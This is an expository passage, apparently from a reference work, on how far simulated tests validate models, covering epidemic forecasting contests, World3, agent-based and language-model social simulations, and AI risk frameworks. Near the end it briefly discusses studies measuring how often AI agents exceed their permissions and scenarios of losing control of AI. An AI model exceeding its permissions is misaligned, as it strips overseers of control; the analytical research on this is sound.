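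One group generated four epidemics with a model of Liberia that simulates individual households, hospitals, treatment units and burial teams. The model's developers had previously calibrated it to real Ebola cases, and it had reproduced the spread across the counties of Liberia and Guinea. The organisers then degraded the data with noise, missing records and imprecise situation reports, which they called the "fog of war". In their account of the data, Ajelli and Merler say they wanted to imitate how officials collected and communicated information during the real outbreak.

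Sixteen academic groups and US government agencies formed eight teams. They knew the data came from a particular published model, and they received a practice data set. They did not know what interventions the epidemics would include, how strong these would be or when they would begin. At five points in each epidemic, they forecast the number of new cases for each of the next four weeks, the height and date of the peak, the final size and other quantities, for a total of 140 targets. No team saw another's forecasts, although the organisers shared graphs of the combined results. The organisers scored every team with the same measures.

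The table gives the average percentage error in the weekly case forecasts. The plain average weights every team's forecasts equally, and the weighted average gives more weight to teams that had been accurate at earlier points. The baseline extrapolates from recent weeks.

| Epidemic | Median team | Plain average | Weighted average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: controlled, good data | 24 | 13 | 9 | 31 |
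| 2: controlled, intermediate data | 48 | 39 | 40 | 37 |
| 3: controlled, poor data | 63 | 51 | 46 | 124 |
| 4: uncontrolled, poor data | 24 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| All four | 40 | 30 | 27 | 57 |

Over all four epidemics, the weighted average had a lower error than any single team, the best of which had an error of 30 per cent. In the second epidemic, however, the best team, with an error of 27 per cent, outperformed both averages, and even the baseline did slightly better than they did. The organisers introduced the weighted average after the contest, so its result is a little less convincing than that of the plain average, which they had been computing throughout.

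More complicated models were not more accurate. One of the two best teams used a model with two adjustable parameters, and so did the worst team. The teams were also overconfident, since the ranges that should have contained the true weekly count half the time did so only 39 per cent of the time.

The models' apparent performance in the fourth epidemic depended heavily on which forecast was scored. The median team's percentage errors in the weekly forecasts were as low as in the first epidemic, but the teams badly misjudged where the outbreak was heading. Noise in the data had created an apparent downturn, and most models treated it as a real decline in transmission. Most predicted a peak during the contest, although the outbreak was still out of control at the end. The median error in the date of the peak was eight weeks, compared with zero in the other three epidemics.

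The organisers had the model that generated the synthetic data, so they could also estimate how predictable the data were. This check is impossible for a real epidemic, because no one has a model that generated it. People who did not know the hidden settings fitted the generating model to the noisy data, and its forecasts were still wrong by 24 per cent on average. Viboud and colleagues warn that this is not a strict upper limit on accuracy, because the conditions differed from those of the contest. The result still suggests that the weighted average, with an error of 27 per cent, had little room to improve, and that much of the error came from the data.

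### Why it helps if somebody else sets the test

Passing a test is more informative when different people write the test and take it, for two reasons. People who have never seen a framework's formula cannot copy it into the rules that produce the outcomes, so a wrong framework is more likely to fail. Whether the simulator matches the world also depends less on whether the framework is right. Suppose outsiders write a simulator that would have a 50% chance of matching the world even if the framework were wrong. Repeated passes could then raise the likelihood ratio to 2, compared with a maximum of about 1 for the invented team's own simulator.

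The framework's authors also cannot revise the simulator after a failure. Some RAPIDD teams changed their forecasting models during the contest, but the forecasts they had already submitted still counted.

The separation was incomplete, because Cécile Viboud and Gerardo Chowell, two of the organisers, were also authors of work on competing models. This does not seem to have given those models an advantage, since one came third and another last. A more serious limitation is that several teams made the same basic assumptions as the generating model about how infection passes between people. If those assumptions were wrong for Ebola, the contest could not have revealed it.

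The organisers wrote that a model needs substantial testing and validation before anyone uses it to generate realistic synthetic data, and that their study "does not provide new insights on the West African outbreak". Each simulated epidemic was a single run of a random process, so another run with the same settings might have ranked the teams differently. The organisers recommended such contests mainly as practice between emergencies and as a way to learn how data quality affects forecasts.

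AI researchers could organise a similar test, in which one group writes several simulators with different causes of failure, including some where human oversight makes no difference. Other groups would use their frameworks to rank the simulated agents by risk before seeing which ones failed. The organisers would then compare each framework's score with that of a simple ranking, such as one based only on access to valuable systems. A good score would show that a framework can rank agents well when its authors did not choose the causes of failure, although the simulators might still omit the causes that matter in practice.

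### Forecasts scored against real deaths

During the Covid-19 pandemic, forecasters could test their models against outcomes that no modeller had generated. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect and archive forecasts each week. Because the hub stored forecasts before the outcomes occurred, teams could not revise failed forecasts without anyone noticing.

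Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks in the 50 US states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole. The baseline model predicted that next week's deaths would equal this week's, with a range based on past changes. The score penalises forecasts for missing the outcome and for giving unnecessarily wide ranges.

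The hub's combined forecast had 39 per cent less error than the baseline, which assumed that deaths would stay the same. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline and 9 did not, although many of the models came from experienced groups. The worst had more than three times the baseline's error. The combined forecast's 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time, but three models' ranges contained it less than 35 per cent of the time.

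The forecasts were least accurate when people most needed them. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. An AI risk score could have the same weakness, working well while systems change slowly but failing when a new kind of agent comes into use.

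Some lessons of the synthetic Ebola contest held up in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. Combining models again worked best, and individual teams were again overconfident. This is fairly weak evidence that lessons from a blind synthetic contest can apply outside it, because earlier work on real influenza and dengue outbreaks had already shown the value of combining forecasts. The results on extra information were less consistent. Ebola teams that explored the patient records and situation reports did better, but using more kinds of data did not guarantee accurate forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. Nobody could have learned from the contest how accurate those forecasts would be.

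Real outcomes are also an imperfect test. States sometimes revised their death counts or reported a backlog all at once. A forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. If a risk framework leads a company to restrict its most dangerous agents, those agents may fail less often than the framework predicted, which will make it look wrong. Evaluators would need to record such restrictions to score the framework fairly.

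A good test also needs a suitable comparison. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compared mathematical models with human experts during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found that the two performed about equally well overall. Evaluators of an AI risk score could ask experienced security staff to rank the same systems. A score that only matches their judgement may save time but adds little knowledge.

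The Forecast Hub kept growing after the period that Cramer and colleagues studied. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Modellers have since developed the hubverse, standard software for running such projects. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* suggests that the hub could have started even earlier in the pandemic if this software had existed. A similar project for AI would also need a regular, comparable count of incidents, which would be harder to produce than the software.

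### Wrong models and wrong scenarios

*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for health departments, tells readers to distinguish forecasts of what will happen from scenario projections of what would happen under stated assumptions. Projections are harder to check, because the assumptions may never come true. In September 2014, CDC modellers projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Sierra Leone and Liberia by the following January if nobody acted. The whole epidemic caused about one-fiftieth of that number. The projection had helped to prompt a large international response, so its assumption did not hold, and the lower total neither refutes nor confirms it.

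The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub faced this problem repeatedly. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 rounds of projections, each covering the next 3 to 12 months. Most rounds combined two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant, to make four scenarios. Four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario.

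When a projection misses, either the scenario did not happen or the model was wrong about what would follow from it. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate the two in three steps:

1. They compared each scenario's assumptions with what later happened. Of the 19 factors they could check, 14 turned out to lie between the high and low values in the scenarios.
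2. They discarded all the weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This happened in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection.
3. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to reality, which left 31 per cent of the original material. They judged the models mainly on that.

On this selected material, the combined projection had 39 to 58 per cent less error than assuming that current levels would continue. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the outcome about 79 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 40 to 42 per cent for individual models. Outcomes fell outside the combined projection's ranges about four times as often as they should have, so Howerton and colleagues are generous in describing its coverage as near the target. The combined projection also predicted only 24 per cent of the periods when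 the disease was increasing.

The models missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though their scenarios correctly bracketed how easily the variant spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people had changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better.

The models sometimes did well for the wrong reasons. If they were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, scenarios further from reality, or weeks that Howerton and colleagues had discarded, did at least as well.

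The same thing could happen to the invented team. Suppose it predicts a failure rate of 29 per cent for a company's agents, assuming ratings of 0.8 for autonomy, 0.8 for access and 0.7 for weakness of oversight. The company then improves its oversight, which halves the last rating, but 29 per cent of tasks still fail. The prediction matches the outcome only because the team assumed the wrong rating. With the true ratings, the formula gives 15 per cent, which is 14 percentage points too low. The team would discover this error only if it had written down its assumed ratings and later measured the real ones.

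Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best scenarios afterwards may make the projections look more accurate than they were. They suggest rerunning the models with corrected assumptions instead. Even this would not directly test a comparison between policies, such as vaccinating children or not, because only one of the two futures occurs.

### Reproducing an influential pandemic model

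On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which used a simulation to estimate how restrictions on daily life would reduce Covid-19 deaths and demand for hospital care. It was one of several modelling exercises that helped persuade British politicians to impose a lockdown. When the team later released a version of the code, CovidSim, software engineers criticised it. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts*, quotes descriptions of it as "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

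Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, reran the simulation and compared his output with values Ferguson had generated. He reproduced the report's main results, and CODECHECK (2020), a scheme for independent checks of research code, published his certificate that May. He used the reimplemented code and a script from Imperial, according to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. The University of Cambridge pointed out that he had not reviewed the epidemiology behind the model.

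The check rebutted an important accusation by showing that the published findings did not depend on an unrepeatable run of faulty software, but it could not establish whether the model described the pandemic well. A similar check of the invented team's simulator would confirm only that anyone who runs the code gets a correlation of about 0.91.

More thorough testing of the code has the same limit. In *Approaches for evaluating veterinary epidemiologic models*, Reeves, Salman and Hill describe animal disease simulation software that must pass more than 1,000 automated tests before each release. Analysts who did not write the program also check it by hand. But Reeves and colleagues say these checks do not show whether a model is useful or adequate for its purpose.

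Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that 19 of CovidSim's 940 input parameters had the most influence on its output, and that the model could magnify uncertainty in those inputs by up to 300 per cent. Its predictions were also substantially biased compared with observed data. They concluded that varying the inputs was not enough, because the structure of the model and the choice of scenario could be wrong too.

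Other assessments were more favourable. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also reproduced the original predictions, and found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if the modellers had assumed a higher initial R0 (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune). Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, a news item about a replication by researchers in Edinburgh, went further and called the modelling "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions".

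Raising R0 after seeing how the epidemic developed is calibration. A good fit then shows that the model's structure could accommodate the data, not that the forecast made in March 2020 was accurate. In a fair test of the corrected model, researchers would fix R0 at the higher value and then predict something they had not used to choose it, such as the course of the epidemic in another country. No such test could fully check the projection for a Britain without restrictions, because the government imposed them.

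## Simulated societies, from system dynamics to language-model agents

Epidemic forecasters can compare their predictions with counts of cases and deaths. People who model whole societies often lack such data for the outcomes they care about most, and since the 1970s critics have accused them of presenting their own assumptions as findings. The same concern now arises for simulations in which language models play citizens, companies or regulators.

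### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics, which Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulates how a system changes over time. In its models, a stock is a quantity that builds up, such as the water in a bath, and flows fill or drain it. Feedback occurs when the level of a stock affects its own flows. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, lists stocks, flows, feedback, time delays and nonlinearity among the concepts people need to understand complex systems.

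Suppose a company's AI agents submit 100 actions a day for human approval, and its reviewers can handle 90. The queue is a stock that grows by 10 a day. After 30 days, with 300 actions waiting, managers hire enough people to raise total capacity to 110 a day. Training takes another 30 days, so the queue reaches 600 before it starts to shrink. Managers who keep hiring while the queue grows will end up with too many reviewers. A model that left out the training delay would show neither the growth from 300 to 600 nor the excess hiring.

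In 1980, Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests for system dynamics models. They saw validation as building confidence that a model is sound and useful for its purpose. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, explain that the tests fall into three groups, covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications.

A structural test of the queue model might check that its units are consistent and that the queue cannot fall below zero. A behavioural test might compare the simulated queue with the company's records. To test the policy implications, the modellers could predict the effect of faster training and then see whether it occurs, or check whether their advice to the company still holds under reasonable changes to the model.

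Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, likewise argues that "there can be no single test or measure of validity". Critics found this approach too permissive. Forrester counted verbal accounts and people's working knowledge as data, and in 1973 the economist William Nordhaus called the result "measurement without data". George Richardson, a leading figure in the field, told Zagonel and Corbet he worried that the list of 17 was so daunting that many modellers might use none of it.

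### The right curve from the wrong model

Passing many tests builds confidence in a model only if a wrong model would fail some of them. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas showed that the most familiar test, comparing a model's output with past data, can miss serious errors. He simulated an epidemic and treated it as reality. In it, people gradually lose their immunity, which causes waves of disease about 32 months apart, and births make the population grow. He then built models of this epidemic with deliberate mistakes.

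One model assumed that immunity was permanent, which removed the true cause of the waves. Barlas raised the model's population growth until newborns supplied enough susceptible people to produce similar waves, and also tuned most of its other settings. The output then passed the standard comparisons with the "real" data.

Three stricter tests exposed the mistake:

- **Nobody recovers.** In the simulated reality, cases rose sharply and then steadily declined. The faulty model kept producing waves.
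- **Fertility halves.** In reality, this only slowed the long-term growth in cases. In the faulty model, the time between waves stretched from 35 to 60 months.
- **The population stops growing.** The real waves continued around a constant level, but the faulty model produced a single rise and fall.

A different model replaced births with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month. It was about as sensitive to changes in its settings as the simulated reality was, so a modeller who checked only sensitivity would have missed the error, but the model failed when nobody recovered.

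Barlas knew how his simulated epidemic would behave under extreme conditions because he had written it. Modellers of a real system have to infer its behaviour under such conditions from theory, published data or expert opinion. If the same expert opinions shaped the model, even a strict test is partly circular.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known system dynamics model is World3, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used for their 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The four concluded that if the world kept pursuing economic growth, food production, industrial output and eventually population would decline in the twenty-first century. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, the model persistently produced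 overshoot followed by collapse, and the book sold 10 million copies.

Economists at Columbia University dismissed *The Limits to Growth* in the *New York Times* as "Garbage In, Garbage Out", according to a web history also called *The Limits to Growth*. In *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, Julien and Freeman (1974) more specifically criticised the book's model for assuming that population and capital grow exponentially and that the feedback limiting this growth acts only after long delays. Their title alludes to Thomas Malthus's argument that population tends to outgrow its food supply.

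A much simpler calculation illustrates this objection. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of a resource, uses 10 in the first year and increases its use by 3 per cent a year. The resource runs out after about 47 years, and doubling the initial supply delays this only to about 66 years. But if technology improves fast enough for total use to fall by 1 per cent a year, even the original 1,000 units never run out. Varying only the initial supply would make the conclusion seem robust, because it would never reveal that the outcome depends on the assumption about technology.

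The same calculation also supports the modellers, because few people would guess that doubling the supply gains only 19 years. They said that World3 showed broad patterns of behaviour and did not predict events in particular years. They also argued that everyone relies on some model of the world, and that the assumptions in a computer model are at least written down, so others can criticise them. Critics at the University of Sussex criticised World3's assumptions at length in Cole's *Models of doom*, which included a reply from the World3 team. The second argument is a good reason to build such a model, but writing assumptions down does not make them more likely to be true.

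### Comparing World3 with later data

Observations made after modellers have settled a scenario's assumptions come from outside the model, so they can count against the scenario. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four World3 scenarios with observed data. In the two that fitted best, growth in food and industrial production halts within a decade or so, but only one ends in collapse. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner had favoured a different collapse scenario.

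These comparisons show that World3, first published half a century ago, has not failed in an obvious way. They are much weaker evidence about collapse, because the scenarios follow similar paths for decades before they diverge, and data from the years of growth barely distinguish between them. If the probability of matching the data so far were 0.8 for a model that ends in collapse and 0.7 for one that doesn't, the match would raise a reader's belief in collapse only from 0.30 to 0.33.

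In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to fit observed data better. The largest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay in pollution transmission and the time needed to develop urban and industrial land. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed, though most variables peaked higher and a few years later than before. The collapse therefore does not depend on the old parameter values, but it may still depend on the equations. Barlas's model with permanent immunity also fitted well after tuning.

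### Many rules, one pattern

System dynamics models track totals, such as the number of people infected. Agent-based models simulate individual people or organisations, whose actions produce the totals. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them, and separate neighbourhoods form even when each household has only a mild preference for similar neighbours.

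An agent-based model like Schelling's shows that a rule is sufficient to produce a pattern. But Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that the rule may not be necessary, because different rules can produce the same overall result. Schelling's model leaves out structural racism and redlining (denying loans to certain neighbourhoods), which could segregate a city even if households had no preference about their neighbours' race.

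In an invented example, a thousand companies require human approval for their AI agents' actions, and nearly all drop the requirement over 15 months. In one model, the cause is imitation. At the start, 2 per cent of companies have dropped approval, and each month each remaining company drops it with a probability equal to half the share that already has. In another model, the cause is rising cost. Reviewers' pay rises steadily, and each company drops approval when the pay passes its limit. The limits follow a bell curve, and companies reach them in month 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 months.

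| Month | Companies without approval: imitation | Companies without approval: cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 3% |
| 6 | 20% | 18% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 84% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 97% |

Anyone with slightly noisy records of the total would struggle to tell these models apart. But suppose that after month 3 a regulator makes every company that has dropped approval restore it permanently. If companies imitate each other, the trend ends, because nobody is left to copy. If costs drive the decision, the other companies keep dropping approval as before, and about 93 per cent of all companies have dropped it by month 15. The regulator could therefore make a very bad decision by relying on a model that reproduces the past almost perfectly.

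### Matching several patterns at once

Volker Grimm and other ecologists developed pattern-oriented modelling to deal with this problem. Modellers look for several patterns in the real system, preferably at different scales, and reject any model that cannot reproduce all of them together. A rule that produces the right total for the wrong reason will probably fail to reproduce one of the other patterns.

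The order in which the thousand companies drop approval would be a useful pattern, because those with the tightest budgets go first in the cost model, whereas budgets make no difference in the imitation model. It would also be useful to see what happens if reviewers' pay stays flat for three months, since the cost model predicts that the trend will pause and the imitation model predicts that it will continue.

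Ecologists used this approach to model natural beech forests in central Europe. An early model reproduced the mosaic of patches at different stages of growth but ignored the forest's vertical layers. Ecologists built a later model to reproduce both. It also matched patterns they had not used to build it, including the age structure of the canopy and the locations of the oldest, largest trees. These additional matches are the best evidence for the model because the modellers did not design its rules to produce them.

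Suppose a wrong model has an even chance of matching each of three unrelated patterns. It would match all three only one time in eight, so matching them all gives a likelihood ratio of up to 8 in a model's favour, compared with 2 for a single pattern. The gain shrinks if the patterns are related or if the modellers add a special rule for each one, and it disappears if the patterns come from the modellers' own simulator.

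### Language models as simulated people

In a generative agent-based model, language models choose the agents' actions. Researchers give each agent a persona, and often a memory, then let the agents talk to one another. Because these agents stand in for people, researchers must show that people would do the same. This step isn't needed when researchers study the AI agents themselves, as in the loss-of-control scenarios, because whatever the agents do is evidence about those agents.

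Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers try to show this. They searched a large database of publications in March 2025, followed up references and selected 35 studies that aimed to simulate human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. They acknowledge as a limitation that one person classified all the studies.

They call validation external if it uses something from outside the model, such as real data or human judgement, and internal if it checks only the model's consistency. It is objective if it compares the model statistically with data or with established models, and subjective if it relies on someone's assessment. The table shows the main methods they found. Some studies used more than one method.

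| Basis for validation | Usual type | Studies using it as a main method |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | External, subjective | 12 |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | External, subjective | 14 |
| Comparison with similar models | External, either kind | 2 |
| Comparison with human-generated data | External, objective | 12 |
| Internal consistency | Internal, objective | 1 |

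Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective validation, often by judging whether the agents seemed believable. Sometimes another language model made that judgment. One team asked GPT-4 whether responses came from an AI or a human, although earlier research suggested that language models may be unreliable at this. Larooij and Törnberg see "obvious circularity" in using language models as judges. Some researchers defend the practice by pointing out that language models can match human raters, but Larooij and Törnberg reply that this mainly shows how poor untrained human raters are.

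External validation in their sense therefore does not always test a simulation against outside outcomes. A language-model judge may have been trained on much the same text as the agents and reflect the same assumptions about how people behave. Comparisons with well-known social patterns have a similar weakness. Language models are trained on scientific literature, so agents that form echo chambers may be reproducing a pattern described in published findings instead of generating it through interaction.

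Comparisons with human data are better, but they often test the wrong thing. Someone who simulates a social network to study its recommendation algorithm needs agents that share and respond to posts as people do. Many researchers instead check whether the agents' posts are written in a human style, which may have no effect on what the algorithm does. Comparing behaviour can reveal important differences. In one study, agents reproduced Reddit users' tendency to follow earlier likes and dislikes, but exaggerated it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also lists such agents' lack of behavioural diversity as a concern.

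The published review found some progress, with about half of the studies including some external, objective validation. The preprint, Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), was more critical. It reported that most studies relied on a single run, although the same prompts can produce different results each time, and that none had done the sensitivity analysis needed to judge reliability.

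### Auditing for robustness

A simulated society can look realistic even when its results depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They had two language-model agents play ten rounds and repeated each condition 30 times.

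The researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but varied the format of this description. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. Two teams that each used only one format could therefore have published confident but opposite conclusions about cooperation.

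The same format change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the game's history had little effect on GPT-5.2. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a result is fragile or stable without checking the particular model and design choice.

Ye and colleagues consider only some kinds of sensitivity a fault. They also simulated 100 social media users and found that a modest increase in initial links between like-minded users raised the share of interaction within groups from 46 to 54 per cent. Real networks also vary in how many of these links they have, so the result helps to define where a claim about echo chambers applies. The layout of a prompt has no counterpart in society, so a result that depends on it is evidence about the software.

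They propose stronger audits for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a simulation to suggest a hypothesis should at least show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Explaining why something happens in society would require more checks, and recommending a policy would require the most. Exploratory work would not need a full audit, which also addresses the complaint that full audits are too burdensome.

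Other methods are also sensitive to design choices, as Ye and colleagues concede, but the fields that use them have developed ways to deal with this. A more basic limitation is that a robust result can still be wrong. The invented team's built-in correlation would remain no matter how many times the agents' ratings were changed, so a finding that passes an audit still needs to be tested against the real world.

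### A simulated market for AI benchmarks

In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds. Its validation protocol is one of the more thorough in this literature. Each company's AI has six capabilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and 13 benchmarks weight them differently. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between the score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark best matches.

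They found that keeping all the benchmark questions secret, rather than publishing them all, narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other 3, which is interesting because secrecy is supposed to stop companies from tailoring their models to the test.

Their protocol has two parts. To validate the simulator itself, they label each structural assumption as calibrated to data, anchored to outside evidence or simply stipulated. To validate the finding, they report several checks:

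- When simple rules replaced the language models' decisions, the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- They repeated the simulation with two other language models, using three runs of each.
- When questions were secret but rewarded the same capabilities as before, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, with no stable pattern.
- When they took the companies' final capabilities and recalculated the scores with the secret weights, the direction of change was right on all 13 benchmarks.
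- A statistical model fitted to the starting conditions accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the changes.

These checks show why the simulator behaves as it does and how much of the finding comes from rules the authors wrote. In the simulator, secrecy has a consistent effect only because secret questions reward a different mix of capabilities. The authors based the size of that difference partly on real benchmark data, but chose its direction for each benchmark by hand.

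In a simplified case with two capabilities, suppose a company's AI rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, and a medical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35. The AI scores 0.57. If the secret questions weight the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the AI has not changed and its users are no more satisfied. If their satisfaction was 0.55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.02 to 0.05, which follows arithmetically from the chosen capabilities and weights.

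The list of benchmarks that get worse also depends on other choices. When Dave and colleagues included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, 4 of the 13 results changed direction. But the result for instruction following held for every set of benchmarks they tried.

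The agreement between the language models and the simple rules is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both versions use the same scoring rules and update companies' beliefs about what benchmarks reward in the same way. Agreement between related climate models has the same weakness. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not test the scoring mechanism.

The simulation still adds something beyond the arithmetic. Scores calculated from the companies' starting capabilities gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks, so the final result depended on how the companies had invested. In another small comparison, the effect on market concentration went in opposite directions when language models made the decisions and when simple rules did. The authors' rules alone did not determine that outcome, but it is hard to know which version is closer to real companies.

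### The case for exploratory use

Dave and colleagues place their evidence on the lower levels of a hierarchy whose highest standard is predicting new real-world data, and they do not claim to predict any real market. They defend using a simulator on the grounds that nobody outside an AI company can observe its investments or its models' true capabilities, and that no natural experiment changes a benchmark's secrecy while keeping everything else fixed. In a simulator, they can make that one change and trace its effects.

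Larooij and Törnberg argue in a preprint that many of the most insightful agent-based models are thought experiments. People value Schelling's model because it shows how a simple process can work, not because it describes a particular city accurately. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model agents can be used this way, because a thought experiment explains something only if people can see why it produces its result, and nobody fully understands why a language model chooses one action over another. But they allow that such agents might help researchers study things simple rules cannot represent, such as how shared stories shape a society.

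This objection largely doesn't apply to the benchmark simulation, because its main result comes from scoring rules that anyone can inspect. That also means the language models contribute little to the result. The simulation shows only that scores can rise without any benefit to users if secret questions shift credit towards capabilities in which companies are already strong. This follows from the scoring rules, but someone designing a benchmark may not have thought of it.

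Dave and colleagues did not test whether any real benchmark has this property. Benchmark organisers could begin to find out by scoring the same AI models on public and secret questions and comparing both sets of scores with users' ratings of the models.

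## Criteria for when a simulated validation should change beliefs

The seven questions below can help readers work out which claim a simulated validation supports and how strongly. They are this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them.

1. What exact claim does the test concern: one about code, a method, an AI system's behaviour or the world?
2. Which results are built-in?
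3. Could the claim have failed, and did the authors define failure beforehand?
4. Who built the simulator, and how much does it share with the framework?
5. Do rival frameworks fail the same test?
6. Does the result survive changes to the simulator?
7. Has anyone checked the simulator against outside outcomes?

Readers should not simply add up the criteria a validation meets, because failing one can be decisive. For example, a result built into the simulator has a likelihood ratio of 1 even if it holds through a thousand changes to the simulator.

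### The claim and the result

The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another, so the first thing to check is whether the authors tested the claim they make. OpenAI's researchers tested theirs by predicting rates of misbehaviour after release and then measuring those rates. Huang and colleagues tested whether their score predicts failures in written scenarios, but conclude that it can predict the risk of losing control before it materialises.

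Evidence for a narrow claim gives only limited support to a broader one. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that a score works in written scenarios, and 0.3 to the claim that it works both there and in the real world. Even proof of the narrow claim would raise the probability of the broad one only to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

The design of Ying and colleagues' main experiment guaranteed that runs without an unauthorised action would have no failures, but it did not guarantee the difference between 9 and 55 per cent in the other runs. One way to find such built-in results is to imagine AI models that behave in the opposite way and check which of the reported numbers would stay the same. When only part of a test comes from the framework's own list, a statistic like Han's coverage can show how much.

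Authors should also say in advance what would count as failure, since they can usually find some standard that their framework meets. For their ten later tasks, Ying and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect would count if agents exceeded their permissions in at least 40 per cent of runs and at least three of the five models reproduced it. Eight tasks met this standard and two did not, with rates of 28 and 20 per cent, so a task could fail the test. Huang and colleagues defined failure for each scenario in advance, but they do not say what correlation would have led them to reject their score.

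Passing a test is weaker evidence for a framework when the standard for passing is lower. Suppose a correct framework would reach a correlation of 0.8 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one with probability 0.1. A pass is then 8 times as likely if the framework is correct. If the authors would have accepted a correlation of 0.5, which the two might reach with probabilities 0.95 and 0.33, a pass is only 2.9 times as likely. Readers who see the actual correlation can use it directly, but they still need to know whether the authors chose it from several possible measures.

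### The simulator and its rivals

A pass can provide stronger evidence when the simulator is more independent of the framework. The organisers of the RAPIDD Ebola contest hid the simulator's settings from the competing teams. The invented team, by contrast, put its own score into its simulator's failure rule, so the likelihood ratio from a pass can be at most about 1. The maximum would be 4 for a simulator with a 0.75 chance of matching the world even if the framework were wrong.

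Outside assessors are not necessarily independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope and, in some cases, could veto publication of negative results.

Passing a test supports a framework only over rivals that would probably have failed it. A framework can therefore have a ratio of 8 compared with random ranking but only 1 compared with a close rival. The Covid-19 forecasting hub's test could separate good models from bad ones, because a third of the individual models did worse than assuming that deaths would stay the same. By contrast, Bouke fits the FORGE-BENCH failure rates reported by Ying and colleagues into his model of loss of control without any new data, so those rates don't favour his account over theirs, or theirs over his.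 They are also weak evidence for Bouke's model, because it could probably have accommodated quite different rates.

A result that depends on an arbitrary setting may be evidence only about that setting. In the invented simulator, halving the score's effect barely changes the share of failures caused by agents with scores above 0.5, but skewing the ratings high changes it substantially. A result this sensitive to a setting has a likelihood ratio near 1 for any claim that covers both versions of the setting. A result that stays stable is stronger evidence only if researchers have varied the features where the simulator probably differs from reality.

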